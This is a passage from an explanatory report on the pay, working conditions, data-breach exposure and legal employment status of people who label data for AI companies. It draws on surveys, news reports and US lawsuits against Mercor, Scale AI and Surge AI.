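Lack of information therefore accounts for some of the low pay on Mechanical Turk. An extra 40 per cent would have raised a wage of $2 to $2.80, still far below the minimum wage. The gap may have been smaller for experienced workers, who knew which clients to avoid, than for an assistant doing tasks chosen at random. Poor information may also have lowered pay indirectly by adding to clients' monopsony power. If workers can't tell how long a task will take or whether the client will pay, a higher price is less likely to attract them, so clients have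 less reason to offer one.

### Scarce skill

A company that needs a tax lawyer has to pay enough to make an evening's work worthwhile. Tax lawyers are relatively scarce, most have other ways to earn money, and several platforms may want to hire the same one. An hour of their work can also be worth more to an AI developer than an hour spent outlining pedestrians, because a marking scheme the lawyer writes can be reused.

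Mercor's advertisements show how much scarcity matters. Fortune (2026) found postings that ranged from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts, and the company gave its average as $86. The type of platform cannot explain this 15-fold difference, because the same company offered both rates. Learning a second language takes years, but a great many people around the world speak two.

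Some people without high-paying professions have done well too. A Verge feature excerpted by Longreads mentions a playwright who made $10,000 a month. Few playwrights could earn that much elsewhere, so the rate must reflect AI companies' demand for good writing more than the playwright's other options. A Mercor contractor told the columnist in Advisor Perspectives that they would never earn as much again. These are success stories, and according to the Verge feature, earning decent money also takes luck, speed and good scores on each platform's productivity measures.

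In November 2025 Mercor cut the pay on one of its largest projects. Ngo (2025), in *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*, reports that contractors on the project, Musen, had been analysing Instagram and Facebook videos for $21 an hour and expected the work to run until December. On 11 November Mercor told them the project was ending because of "project scope changes", and soon afterwards offered them places on a new project, Nova, at $16 an hour. One person who switched found the tasks nearly identical.

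Musen had about 5,000 labellers at its peak, according to Wilkins in *AI Companies Are Treating Their Workers Like Human Garbage*. In an email, Mercor promised them steadier work and a higher limit on weekly hours. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, pointed out that the job descriptions had called Musen temporary. A spokeswoman called the contractors' claims "inaccurate" without giving details. More hours could make up for the lower rate, but somebody who had worked 30 hours a week at $21 would need to work more than 39 hours at $16 to earn the same $630.

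The number of labellers who refused the 24 per cent cut would be a useful measure of Mercor's monopsony power, but neither report gives it. If the elasticity were 0.1, about 130 of 5,000 labellers would have left, and if it were 4, about 3,300 would have. One worker who accepted the cut said that many had wanted to boycott Nova but could not afford to.

The Musen cut is only a limited test of how secure expert pay is, because reviewing short videos does not require a rare qualification and thousands of people were already doing it for Mercor. The company would find it harder to cut a surgeon's rate by a quarter, because the surgeon has better options. But experts' projects can also end at short notice, as Katya's did, and a high hourly rate doesn't protect them if the client stops needing their specialism. *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (Hendrix,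 2026) describes Posada's book as tracing the spread of gig-style terms to doctors and lawyers.

### Is low pay fair if people choose the work?

The usual defence of low pay has three premises:

1. People choose the work freely, so it must be better for them than anything else they could do with the time.
2. The pay can beat what is available locally, especially for people in poor countries.
3. Labellers can work at home and choose their hours, which makes up for some of the lower pay.

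Defenders conclude that forcing pay up could harm workers, because some clients would stop buying labels and their workers would lose work they had chosen over all their other options.

Horton and Chilton's research gives some support to the first premise. They wanted to find the lowest wage that Mechanical Turk workers would accept, so they made each round of a clicking task pay less than the one before. In the lowest-paying version, the first round paid about two thirds of a cent, and the rate halved every ten rounds. At six seconds a round, a worker earned about $4 an hour at the start, $2 after ten rounds and $1 after 20. Someone who stopped after 20 rounds presumably would not work for less than about $1 an hour.

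The median lowest wage that workers would accept was an estimated $1.38 an hour, based on two experiments with 92 and 198 participants. A quarter of the workers would accept 32 cents an hour or less. By these estimates, many people who earned $2 an hour on Mechanical Turk were paid more than the minimum they would have accepted.

The $1.38 estimate is rough, though. A worker's lowest acceptable wage should not depend on what the client offers, but in the second experiment it did. It was typically 71 cents an hour among people who could make at most 10 cents in total, and $1.56 among those who could make up to 30 cents. Horton and Chilton think some workers were aiming to earn a set amount instead of judging each round on its pay. In the better-paid group, 33 of 99 people stopped at a multiple of five cents, compared with about 22 expected by chance. Even those who did the most rounds spent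 less than 15 minutes on the task. The estimate therefore measures what people will accept for a few more minutes of clicking when they are already at the computer, which may be much less than they would want for a full week's work.

Venezuelans could earn far more from platforms than from a local pension, and *Deeply Embedded Wages* (Posada, 2024) calls the work a viable way for many of them to earn a flexible income in dollars. *The Condition of the Turking Class* (2010) argues more generally that online work gives people in poor countries access to buyers in rich ones. If this has the same effects as migration, the gains could be enormous. But migrants who take legal jobs in the United States are generally entitled to the American minimum wage, which doesn't apply to someone labelling for an American client from Caracas.

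Flexibility matters most to people who could not otherwise work, such as those who care for children or have a disability. It is worth less when labellers have to wait for tasks, because they can't fully choose when to work. On two of the platforms Posada studied, tasks could appear at any time, including the early morning, and soon run out. Some labellers on one of these platforms paid $3 to $5 a month to join private groups whose software alerted them to new tasks.

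One reply to the defence is that labellers often can't know what they are agreeing to. The people in Horton and Chilton's experiments could see exactly what the next round would pay and how long their rounds were taking. A labeller who accepts an ordinary task may not know how long it will take or whether the client will reject the work, and may already have spent unpaid time on training and tests. This objection is weaker for people who have done the work for months, since they know roughly what they earn for their time.

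Labellers' dependence on the work is a more serious problem for the defence that they chose it. Choosing a job shows that it is better than the alternatives, but a person whose alternatives are terrible will accept almost anything, so their consent is very weak evidence that the pay is fair. If a labeller would accept $1.38 an hour for work worth $20 an hour to the client, any wage between the two leaves both better off than no deal, so the argument from choice supports $15 just as well as $2. That argument is a good reason not to abolish the work, but a weak reason to keep pay where it is, unless a rise would cause clients to stop buying.

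Critics also object that platforms alone set the terms. Posada, Quijano and Tubaro found that Remotasks capped the hours it would pay for and had unclear rules for bonuses and penalties. Mario, one of the labellers Posada interviewed, asked a platform why it had not counted the hours from one of his night shifts. It had removed him from the group by that evening.

Labellers differ in how easily they can leave a platform whose pay they dislike. Lawyers can usually go back to practising law. Some Venezuelan labellers proposed a strike for better conditions, but it never took place because they depended too heavily on the platform. A defender of the platforms could argue that supermarkets also set their prices alone, and that shoppers who dislike the prices go elsewhere, but this comparison holds only to the extent that labellers can leave too.

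## What is the work like apart from pay?

Many people label data because they can do it at home and at hours that suit them, and for some it is the only paid work they can get. Fan Yang's interviewees in China and Australia included people who could not find a full-time job because of a disability or pregnancy. Online labelling doesn't require commuting or sitting at a desk for eight hours at a stretch.

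Women who look after children or elderly parents are in a similar position. Mushro (2025) surveyed 30 labellers in Latin America between May and August 2025 and argues in *From Double to Triple Burden* that caring duties draw women into the work. Respondents gave financial independence as their main reason for doing it, and several women reported no discrimination. That is plausible for simple tasks such as outlining a car, because the client cannot tell who did the work.

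The survey can't show how common these experiences are, because Mushro reached people through online groups and asked them to pass the questionnaire on. Mushro is also affiliated with Sapien AI, a company that uses labellers. The paper reports that 68.8 per cent of respondents were women. In a sample of 30 or fewer, only 11 people out of 16 gives that percentage, so nearly half apparently did not answer the question. The paper also has no figures on men's caring duties for comparison.

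More demanding tasks can be enjoyable in themselves. When OpenAI surveyed 19 of the labellers who worked on InstructGPT, nearly all agreed that the task was enjoyable and engaging. These labellers were carefully selected, could talk to the researchers, and were answering questions from their client, so people on other projects may feel differently.

In Bangladesh, people in poor communities often see online work as a respected technology job, according to *'Ghostcrafting AI'* (Rahman and Sultana, 2025). The study is based on eight months of fieldwork in 2024 and 2025, which included observing computer training centres and interviewing 34 people who worked on online platforms or trained others to. The work is also open to people without a degree, and 26 of the 34 did not have one. Abdullah, who is 29, gave up a job in a clothes shop that paid $100 a month and now does data entry, labelling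 and logo design. He has no computer, so he rents a desk at a training centre, and he works part-time at a fuel station because his online income is too low.

Only 15 of the 34 did any labelling. Most used Upwork or Fiverr, where freelancers sell design, programming and other services directly to clients. The researchers found them through training centres, charities, social media and referrals, so they would have been less likely to meet people who had given up on online work.

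### Choosing when to work

Labellers on open platforms are usually free to turn work down but may not find any when they want it. Mushro describes María, a 34-year-old mother in Caracas, who logs on to Remotasks at 4 a.m. because all the tasks can be gone 15 minutes later. She then keeps checking the page while she looks after her family. Companies advertise freedom, but workers can't leave their screens for fear of missing a task, which Mushro calls the "flexibility paradox".

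Clients' deadlines also restrict people's hours. Half of the people Rahman and Sultana interviewed described constant pressure to be available. Freelancers teach one another a "Last-Message-Rule", under which the worker must always send the final message in a conversation. One man felt he had to answer every client within an hour, and another said his ranking fell because he had gone on holiday with his family. This pressure is probably weaker in microtask labelling, since someone who outlines pedestrians has no client to reply to.

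Shamim, a 27-year-old in Dhaka, works online full-time and values his independence, partly because good local jobs often go to people with connections. But he often wonders whether he should have taken a nine-to-five job. He would recommend online work to students and housewives as a part-time job, but finds it too irregular to live on. Many people elsewhere do work online part-time, for less than ten hours a week.

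### Projects that start and stop

Work arrives irregularly because demand for labels comes in bursts. An idle contractor costs a supplier very little, so suppliers have good reason to recruit more people than they need. Contractors find out how much work there is only after the interviews and paperwork.

Uber's contractors have had this experience even at high rates of pay. The company has expanded from giving its drivers small tasks to recruiting white-collar workers to train AI for clients such as Google. For the Business Insider article *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours, chaotic scheduling*, Bitter (2026) spoke to four of these contractors, two of whom had recently lost the work. All four said that Uber paid more per hour than their earlier AI-training jobs.

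Uber had told two of the workers by email that their schedules would be flexible and that they should expect 20 to 40 hours a week, with managers deciding how many. But they had to do at least 70 per cent of those hours between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. Pacific time. Someone working 40 hours would have to do at least 28 of them in that window, which would rule out most people with another full-time job in California. Some contractors got close to full-time hours, while others got none and had to check again the following week. Uber recruited one person for a job at $150 an hour, never gave him any work, and wrote in December that the project had ended.

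Four people can't represent Uber's whole contract workforce, and neither Uber nor Google responded to Bitter. But people whom researchers recruited in different ways also report irregular work. In Bangladesh, at least 14 of the 34 interviewees said their workload and income changed from month to month. Women in Mushro's survey mentioned a shortage of work more often than anything except low pay and lack of benefits. The former journalist Katya lost her first Mercor project within days. Irregular work is therefore likely to affect most labellers who are paid by the task or project, whether they earn $1 an hour or $150. Staff at outsourcing firms have more protection from week to week, but they can also lose their jobs when a client leaves.

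Other labellers work long hours. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* reports a December 2025 survey of 134 Kenyan data workers, of whom 70 typically worked at least 40 hours a week and 28 worked less than 30. All the respondents had joined a workers' messaging channel, so the survey probably under-represents people who do an occasional task in the evening. Its ten questions did not cover contract terms or who set the hours.

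### Supervision by software

Managers cannot watch thousands of people working at home, so they leave much of the supervision to software that assigns work, monitors it, rates it and cuts off workers' access. Researchers call this algorithmic management. It includes the quality checks that clients rely on. Gold questions test whether labels are right, but a labeller's score on them can also determine whether the labeller gets more work.

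Supervisors in labelling offices use similar methods. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* summarises earlier studies which found that labelling centres continuously measured speed, volume and accuracy, and that workers were under constant pressure to meet daily targets. Labellers in India and Madagascar described close surveillance and rising demands for output. These accounts come from employees as well as platform workers, so being an employee does not necessarily bring more freedom during the working day.

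On freelancing sites, much depends on the ratings clients give. One Bangladeshi worker complained that clients think four stars out of five is a good review, when on Fiverr it does real damage. Suppose a worker has 20 five-star reviews and then gets one with two stars. Their average falls to 4.86, and they need nine more five-star reviews to raise it to 4.9. Some workers take on many small, badly paid jobs to raise their ratings. Others do extra work without pay because they fear a bad review.

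Ratings can help people with no other way to prove themselves. A client in London knows nothing about a training centre in Dhaka, but can see that somebody has completed 200 jobs well. Shamim complained that local employers hire through connections, and he can at least earn a record of good work. But he can't take his Fiverr rating to another site, so the better his record, the more he has to lose by leaving.

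### Closed accounts

When a platform closes or suspends a labeller's account (deactivation), the labeller loses access to the work and usually the record they have built up. Twelve of the 34 people in Rahman and Sultana's study said that automated systems had penalised or permanently banned them without enough explanation or any human review. One had built a chatbot to detect abusive language, and the platform's software flagged his account because of the offensive phrases he had uploaded to test the chatbot. Labellers who work on abusive text could easily have the same problem.

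Another man moved from Bangladesh to Japan to study, found that his old account no longer worked and opened a new one. The platform suspended both, presumably because its software flagged him for running several accounts. Such software may not be able to distinguish that from replacing an account that has stopped working.

Platforms do have to deal with cheating. Some of the same interviewees described borrowing a relative's identity papers, pretending to be in the United States, or hiding phone numbers in pictures so that clients could pay them directly and avoid the site's 20 per cent fee. One man's American profile, which he ran through a friend's computer, earned far more than his Bangladeshi one had. Twelve interviewees said that clients paid South Asians less or treated them worse, which helps explain why some workers hid their location. But a client who pays extra for a worker in a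 particular country may have a legitimate reason, such as needing an American accent.

Even accurate software for detecting cheats will lead a platform to close many honest people's accounts if cheats are rare. If a platform has 10,000 labellers and 200 of them cheat, software that catches 95 per cent of the cheats and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everyone else will flag 190 cheats and 196 honest people. If the platform closes every flagged account, more than half of those accounts will belong to honest people.

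A person reviewing each case could correct many of these mistakes, but where labellers are plentiful it is cheaper to replace them. Platforms also have a reason to keep their explanations vague, since telling cheats how the software caught them would help them avoid it next time. That might justify withholding the details of a detection method, but not refusing to let anyone appeal.

Managers can end contracts just as abruptly. Uber dismissed one of its AI-training contractors after about a week, by an email that gave no reason. Another contractor learned from colleagues, outside the work channels, that a member of his team had gone. Nobody outside the platforms knows how often labellers lose access, or how often they lose it by mistake. The Bangladeshi study's figure of about a third includes temporary penalties as well as bans, and it can't be applied to labellers elsewhere.

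### Working for an unnamed client

AI developers have good reasons for secrecy. A description of the tasks might reveal an unreleased product, and if test questions and their answers became public, a model could learn the answers and score well without being any better. Developers therefore ask suppliers to keep projects confidential, and suppliers pass the obligation on to labellers.

Confidentiality makes it harder for labellers to build a career. In 14 cases that Rahman and Sultana recorded, clients strictly limited whether workers could mention their work or show it to others. Six people said that clients had pressed them to sign confidentiality agreements, eight had been threatened with legal action for including past work in their portfolios, and nine had been offered extra money to stay anonymous. Many of these cases probably concerned designs or websites, which are easier to show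 to a future client than labelled images. But an expert who has spent a year writing marking schemes may still have little to show the next employer.

Labellers who don't know what their work is for can't object to it. Someone who outlines objects in drone footage may be helping farmers count cattle or helping an army find targets, and the task can look the same in both cases.

Of the 134 Kenyan respondents, 79 said they had at some time worked directly for a large technology company, including 51 for OpenAI and 35 for Meta. The questionnaire's instructions excluded work through outsourcing firms or platforms. The result is surprising because these companies usually buy labels through suppliers. Some respondents may have named the company whose product they worked on instead of the one that paid them.

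Secrecy also makes the work harder to research, because people who could lose their accounts for talking about it will be wary of strangers with questionnaires. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, labellers research their own workplaces and publish what they find, which avoids part of this problem because they already know the work and have their colleagues' trust. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* cites one of these studies, Wilington Shitawa's *Click Captives* (2024), in arguing that labelling brings income to places with few formal jobs, while the same lack of jobs allows employers to exploit people. Workers who volunteer for such a project are likely to have strong views about their jobs, so their reports are better evidence of how a practice works than of how many people it affects.

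### Violent and sexual material

People usually have to label examples of violent or sexual material before a model can recognise it. Somebody also has to write dangerous requests and judge a chatbot's answers to teach it to refuse them. The usual quality checks increase the exposure. If three people label each picture in a set of 10,000 disturbing pictures, they will view 30,000 pictures between them, not counting any that supervisors check.

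Two thirds of the Kenyan respondents, 89 of 134, saw graphic content in their work, and sixty saw it every day. The survey defined graphic content to include violence, self-harm, hate speech and sexual abuse. Half of the respondents also did content moderation, so these figures do not describe labelling alone. But even if all 67 moderators saw graphic content, at least 22 of the 67 respondents who did no moderation must have seen it too, in labelling or other data work.

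People who saw more graphic content did not earn more, even after the researchers accounted for hours and experience. Men reported more exposure than women and did moderation more often. Half of the respondents who said they had worked directly for a large technology company saw graphic content every day, compared with about a third of the others. The researchers warn against concluding that direct employment causes the difference, because they did not ask whether those jobs were current or past.

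The survey measured exposure to disturbing material but not whether it caused harm. Studies of content moderators have found high levels of stress and symptoms similar to those of post-traumatic stress disorder, but most of this research covers social media. A labeller who sees one violent picture a week has far less exposure than a moderator who watches violent videos all day, but a labeller who spends months outlining wounds may have a similar amount.

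In January 2025, contractors sued Scale AI in a federal court in California, alleging that the work had harmed them psychologically. They said they had to handle prompts about violence and abuse without adequate protection. Scale AI replied that it warns workers about sensitive material, lets them opt out at any time and gives them access to health and wellbeing programmes.

Such measures could help, but labellers have a real choice to opt out of a disturbing project only if they can move to another at the same rate. If opting out means two weeks without work, they have to decide whether avoiding the pictures is worth the lost income. A warning also works best before people accept a project, when they have not yet spent time on its training and tests. Neither the lawsuit nor the reply can show how many labellers do this kind of work, but it is probably concentrated in certain projects, since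 most street scenes and legal questions contain nothing disturbing.

### What labellers hand over

Labellers give companies a lot of personal information, often before they have earned anything. Katya had to agree to a background check and install monitoring software before she could start at Mercor. A company that hires strangers to work from home needs some way to check who they are and whether they are doing the work themselves, but collecting more information means that more can be stolen.

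In March 2026 hackers planted malware in LiteLLM, a widely used software tool, and through it got into Mercor's systems. They had access between 24 and 30 March and downloaded personal data, according to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026). In early April, while it was still investigating, Mercor emailed workers about an incident. It sent the notice to those affected in late June and offered them two years of free credit monitoring.

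Mercor (2026) also said that only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had had sensitive information affected, and that it had found no evidence of fraud. It did not give a number, but even 1 per cent of five million would be 50,000 people. Mercor has about 30,000 contractors, so it has signed up roughly 160 people for each one. Most of those people have presumably given it some personal details and received little or no work.

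Contractors who had trained AI through Mercor soon filed lawsuits. In April, the trade publication HR Dive found at least four class actions in the federal court for Northern California. Later that month, Bindley (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal that there were at least seven.

The plaintiffs describe a much larger theft than Mercor has confirmed. Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, a law firm's summary of one complaint, lists 211 gigabytes of candidates' records, including US Social Security numbers; about 3 terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents; and 939 gigabytes of source code and internal data. The complaint took these figures from public reports, so it does not independently confirm them. A hacking group called Lapsus$ published samples of what it said was the stolen data. The samples appeared to include internal messages and two videos of contractors talking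 to Mercor's AI systems, according to Fortune (2026), citing TechCrunch.

According to Bindley, plaintiffs also allege that before the theft Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the results with clients, used recorded interviews to train AI models, and passed on background checks in breach of federal rules. Mercor said it strongly disputed "the speculative claims in these lawsuits". Katya's account supports the claim about monitoring, but it doesn't show who saw the results.

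If the plaintiffs are right about what the hackers took, credit monitoring will solve only part of the problem, because people can't change their face or voice as they can a password. Some contractors may also have lost work because of the breach. Meta paused its projects with Mercor and later ended them, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. Mercor says that all the leading AI laboratories have since increased their work with it, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's departure unless Mercor does not count Meta as one of them.

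## Are data labellers employees in law?

Most labour law protects only employees, and platforms generally treat labellers as independent contractors. Labellers who wait unpaid for tasks or lose their work overnight therefore often have no legal claim. Courts look at how the worker and the company behave in practice, so a contract that calls the worker a contractor does not settle the question. If she turns out to be an employee, the company has misclassified her and may owe her years of back pay.

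The US Labor Department described the main federal consequences of contractor status in a proposal in the Federal Register (2026). A company does not have to pay independent contractors the minimum wage or overtime, or keep records of their work. Contractors generally get no health insurance, pension contributions or paid time off from the company, and they pay both halves of the payroll tax that funds public pensions and health care for the elderly. Some states give employees further rights. In California, these include meal and rest breaks and repayment of business expenses, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, an article by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents employees.

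| | Employee in California | Independent contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage in 2026 | $16.90 an hour ($7.25 under federal law) | None |
| Overtime | At least one and a half times normal pay after eight hours in a day or 40 in a week | None |
| Paid sick leave | At least 40 hours a year | None |
| Breaks | Meal and rest breaks | None |
| Business expenses | The employer repays them | The worker pays them |
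| Payroll tax | The employer pays half | The worker pays both halves |

Protection from dismissal depends more on the country. Most American employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason, so a labeller in California who became an employee would still have little job security. In Germany, an employer with more than ten staff needs a good reason to dismiss anyone who has worked there for more than six months, but contractors don't have this protection.

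The Labor Department argues that contractors lose less than this suggests, because companies in a competitive labour market have to pay them more to make up for the missing benefits. It cites a study in which independent contractors earned 3 per cent more per week than employees in comparable jobs. But a contractor who earns $20,000 a year pays roughly $1,300 more in payroll tax than an employee on the same income, before a partial deduction. That is about 6.5 per cent of her earnings, so the extra 3 per cent would not cover the tax. The argument also depends on companies competing for workers, which clients on Mechanical Turk had little need to do.

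Being an employee does not solve every problem with pay. Most of the American labellers whom CWA and TechEquity surveyed were employees, yet many respondents went unpaid when there were no tasks. An employee can at least claim pay for those hours, although she may have to show that her waiting counted as work.

### California's ABC test

Suppose Dana, a labeller in Fresno, rates chatbot answers for a platform with its own crowd. She chooses her hours, can turn down any task and also has an account with a rival platform. The platform's software times her and takes screenshots of her computer. The platform pays a fixed $6 per task. It expects each task to take 20 minutes, which would be $18 an hour, but most take Dana half an hour, so she usually earns $12 an hour.

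California applies what lawyers call the ABC test. Dana counts as an employee unless the platform proves all three of these conditions:

1. She is free from its control and direction, both under the contract and in fact.
2. Her work is outside the usual course of its business.
3. She customarily runs an independent trade or business of the same kind.

Dana decides when to work and which tasks to accept, which gives the platform some basis for arguing that it does not control her. But the platform decides how long a task should take, watches her do it and sets the price. A judge could reasonably find that she is not free from its direction.

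The platform has a much harder time proving that Dana's work is outside its usual business, because it sells the labels she makes. A plumber who mends a pipe at the platform's office would easily meet this condition, but a labeller almost certainly doesn't. Failing this condition alone would make Dana an employee, even if the platform exercised no control over her.

Dana also doesn't seem to run a business. She has no clients of her own, doesn't advertise and can't set a price. Her account with the rival platform shows she is free to work elsewhere, but the condition requires an established business, and having two accounts is more like having two part-time jobs.

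An open marketplace would have a better defence than Dana's platform. Amazon could have argued that Mechanical Turk's business was connecting clients with workers, and that labelling was the clients' business. Uber made a similar argument about its drivers, but California courts were not persuaded, since a company that sells rides is hard to describe as just a software firm. The argument would have been somewhat stronger for Mechanical Turk, where clients set the prices and judged the work. California voters exempted app-based drivers from the ABC test in 2020, but the exemption does not cover labellers.

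### The federal test

Federal wage law has no such presumption. Judges look at the "economic reality" of the arrangement to decide whether the worker depends on the company for work, as an employee typically does, or is in business for herself. On 19 November 2026 the Labor Department issued a final rule on how it will apply this test. Randall (2026), in *DOL finalizes independent contractor rule, easing advisor classification fears*, explains that the rule has five factors. The two "core" factors are control over the work and the worker's opportunity for profit or loss. If both point to the same status, it is very likely the right one.

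The rule takes effect on 22 January 2027, according to WisBusiness' *New federal rule reduces ambiguity for worker classification* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the law firm Michael Best. The rule will guide the Department's inspectors, but judges make the final decisions and may weigh the factors differently.

The control factor mostly favours Dana's platform. Under the rule, workers look like contractors if they decide their own schedule, projects and workload and can work for other businesses, and Dana can do all of this. The timer and the screenshots suggest employment, though perhaps not very strongly. Under the Department's February proposal, deadlines and quality standards do not count as control if they are of the kind that businesses commonly agree with one another. The platform could describe its time limits as deadlines and its gold questions as quality control.

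The opportunity for profit or loss supports treating Dana as an employee. She can raise her earnings only by working longer or faster, which is typical of an employee under the rule. In one of the proposal's examples, a construction worker who is paid a fixed hourly rate and assigned tasks by her company has no real opportunity for profit in that job, even though she also owns a successful food truck. By the same reasoning, whatever Dana earns from a rival platform would not make her a business owner on this one.

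The platform could argue that Dana, unlike the construction worker, picks her own tasks, and that picking well takes initiative. This was partly true on Mechanical Turk, where workers could earn considerably more by avoiding bad clients. But on a platform that offers everyone the same rate for much the same work, a labeller can earn little more by choosing tasks well.

With the core factors pointing in opposite directions, the remaining three matter more:

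- Skill favours Dana if the platform taught her everything she needs, and favours the platform if it hired her for expertise she already had.
- Permanence is unclear, because her account is open-ended but the projects come and go.
- Integration concerns whether her work is part of a larger production process. The proposal contrasts a newspaper editor, who plans the paper together with its staff, with a freelance journalist who sends in an article every two or three weeks. Dana works alone like the journalist, but her ratings pass through reviewers and software into a single dataset.

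Dana probably has the better case, but a judge could decide either way. Randall says the final rule also includes examples about digital platform workers, which will matter most to labellers whose circumstances closely resemble those in the examples.

### Does the new rule make misclassification easier?

The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close links to trade unions, argues in *Department of Labor proposes new rule* that the proposal would make misclassification easier. Bloomberg Government's *Labor Department Seeks to Expand Gig Worker Status Rules* (2026) reported that it would make it easier for gig companies to classify workers as contractors. The Department says the new approach is no more or less permissive than the one its inspectors already use.

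These claims are compatible because they make different comparisons. The Department told its inspectors on 1 May 2025 to stop applying a rule from 2024, and it compares the new rule with the guidance they have used since. Compared with the 2024 rule, the new approach looks worse for labellers in at least two ways. The 2024 rule listed supervision through technology as a possible sign of control, and it treated work central to a company's business as a sign of employment. Both would have helped Dana. Under the February proposal, the integration factor expressly does not measure how important her work is to the business.

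The legal basis for giving two factors extra weight is also open to dispute. When the U.S. Department of Labor introduced the 2024 rule, it objected that "core factors" were in tension with long-standing case law. Randall reports that 86.3 per cent of about 16,500 public comments supported dropping the 2024 rule, but the commenters were not a random sample of workers. Lawyers at Michael Best expect the rules to keep reversing as administrations change.

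### Where the two tests disagree

According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Employee or Independent Contractor Status Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2026), the new rule does not override state or local law, so Dana could be a contractor under federal law and an employee under California's. Massachusetts, New Jersey and Vermont also use versions of the ABC test for at least some purposes.

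| Facts about Dana | California's ABC test | Federal economic reality test |
|---|---|---|
| She chooses her hours and tasks | Helps the platform on control, but cannot win the case for it | Points to contractor, on a core factor |
| Software times and watches her | Points to employee | Points to employee, but may count for little |
| She can earn more only by working longer or faster | Relevant to whether she has a business | Points to employee, on a core factor |
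| Labels are what the platform sells | Enough to make her an employee | Not a factor in itself |
| Likely result | Employee | Uncertain, leaning towards employee |

Employee status under California law is also worth more money to her than federal employee status. At $12 an hour she earns $4.90 less than the state minimum wage, or $122.50 less in a 25-hour week. Federal employee status would not raise her pay, because $12 is above the federal minimum of $7.25 and she works too few hours for overtime. The federal test matters most to labellers who earn very little or work more than 40 hours a week, especially in states with no higher minimum wage of their own.

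The ABC test creates the opposite problem for expert labellers. Suppose a tax lawyer with her own practice writes marking schemes for the same platform. She negotiated $200 an hour, hires an assistant and works for two other platforms. Both core federal factors suggest that she is a contractor. In California, she would still be doing the platform's usual work, so the platform would fail the test even though she has her own practice.

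California has tried to deal with such cases by exempting several professions, including state-licensed lawyers and accountants who are practising their profession. An older test, which focuses mainly on control, applies to them instead. But it is debatable whether somebody who writes marking schemes for a chatbot is practising law. The Labor Department considers the ABC test too restrictive because failing any one condition rules out contractor status. King & Siegel defend its strictness, arguing that the older test let companies design arrangements that looked independent on paper but worked like employment.

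### The lawsuits against labelling platforms

*Otey v. CrowdFlower*, an early American test case, began in a federal court in California in 2012. CrowdFlower passed clients' microtasks to workers on Mechanical Turk and other sites. Christopher Otey, who had done some of these tasks, claimed that he and others were employees and that the company had paid them less than the minimum wage. The two sides settled for about $585,000, and the judge approved the agreement in 2015 without a trial on whether the workers were employees.

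Otey sued before California adopted the ABC test for wage claims in 2018. Steve McKinney, a former Scale AI worker, could rely on the test when he filed a class action in San Francisco in December 2024 against Scale, the staffing firm HireArt and senior executives including Alexandr Wang. According to King & Siegel's summary, he alleged that Scale's software took periodic screenshots of labellers' computers, and that the company cut their pay when they exceeded its time estimates and moved them to lower-paid projects without notice. In the complaint, he called this control "Orwellian".

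Scale disputed the claims. After mediation by a retired judge, it agreed to pay $12.5 million without admitting liability. The fund covers people who worked as labellers for Scale or Smart Ecosystem, or through HireArt, while living in California between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026. King & Siegel report that the court has granted preliminary approval, which allows the lawyers to notify these people. The judge must still decide whether to grant final approval, after class members have had a chance to object or opt out.

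Before lawyers' fees, the fund would pay an average of $1,250 each if 10,000 labellers shared it, or $250 each if 50,000 did.

The settlement does not establish that Scale's labellers were employees. No judge ruled on their status, so labellers who sue another platform cannot rely on the case as a precedent. King & Siegel read Scale's willingness to pay as a sign that such companies find the ABC test hard to pass. That is plausible, but a law firm looking for clients with similar claims has an interest in saying so, and the amount reveals little about how likely Scale was to lose. A company with a 50 per cent chance of losing $25 million and one with a 12.5 per cent chance of losing $100 million both have an expected loss of $12.5 million. Either might settle for that amount, which would also save it legal costs.

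Chloe Agape, another former Scale worker, sued the company and HireArt on 9 May 2025. Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit* reports that she joined as a contractor in November 2023, became an hourly employee by March 2024 and moved to a salary in June. According to her complaint, she did similar work in all three positions. If so, it would be harder to argue that the nature of the work explains why Scale treated her first as self-employed and then as an employee, although the company may have controlled her more closely once she joined the staff. Agape also alleges that Scale left meetings and phone calls out of her paid hours, and that she got no meal or rest breaks even as a full-time employee.

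On the day she sued, the Labor Department dropped an investigation, under way since at least August 2024, into whether Scale, HireArt and Upwork had broken federal wage law. Gazetteer SF links the decision to the Trump administration's looser enforcement on contract work. The timing makes that likely, since the Department had stopped applying the 2024 rule in its own investigations eight days earlier. Neither a dropped investigation nor a settlement establishes whether a company broke the law, and workers can still sue.

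Later that month, on 20 May, a labeller sued Surge AI in a California state court. Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) describes a proposed class action, so a judge must agree before the case can go ahead on behalf of other labellers. The labeller claims that Surge deliberately misclassified people who worked on projects for Meta, OpenAI and others, and so denied them the minimum wage, overtime and breaks.

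*Clarkson Represents Surge AI Workers in Labor Law Class Action*, published by the labeller's own lawyers at Clarkson Law Firm, alleges that Surge required unpaid training and gave workers little or no say over their projects, pay, clients or deadlines. Under the ABC test, those facts would count against Surge on control, but the stronger argument is again that supplying labels is Surge's business. The claims about pay and projects would matter more under the federal test. The suit seeks back pay, penalties and a court order to stop the alleged practices. The allegations alone do not establish whether Surge's labellers are employees.

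Workers have also sued Mercor. Misclassification suits are expensive to defend and can end in very large awards, so companies often prefer to settle. Many platforms' contracts send disputes to private arbitration, which gives courts fewer chances to rule. American labellers have therefore won money without a ruling on whether they are employees.

### Can a worker who may refuse every task be an employee?

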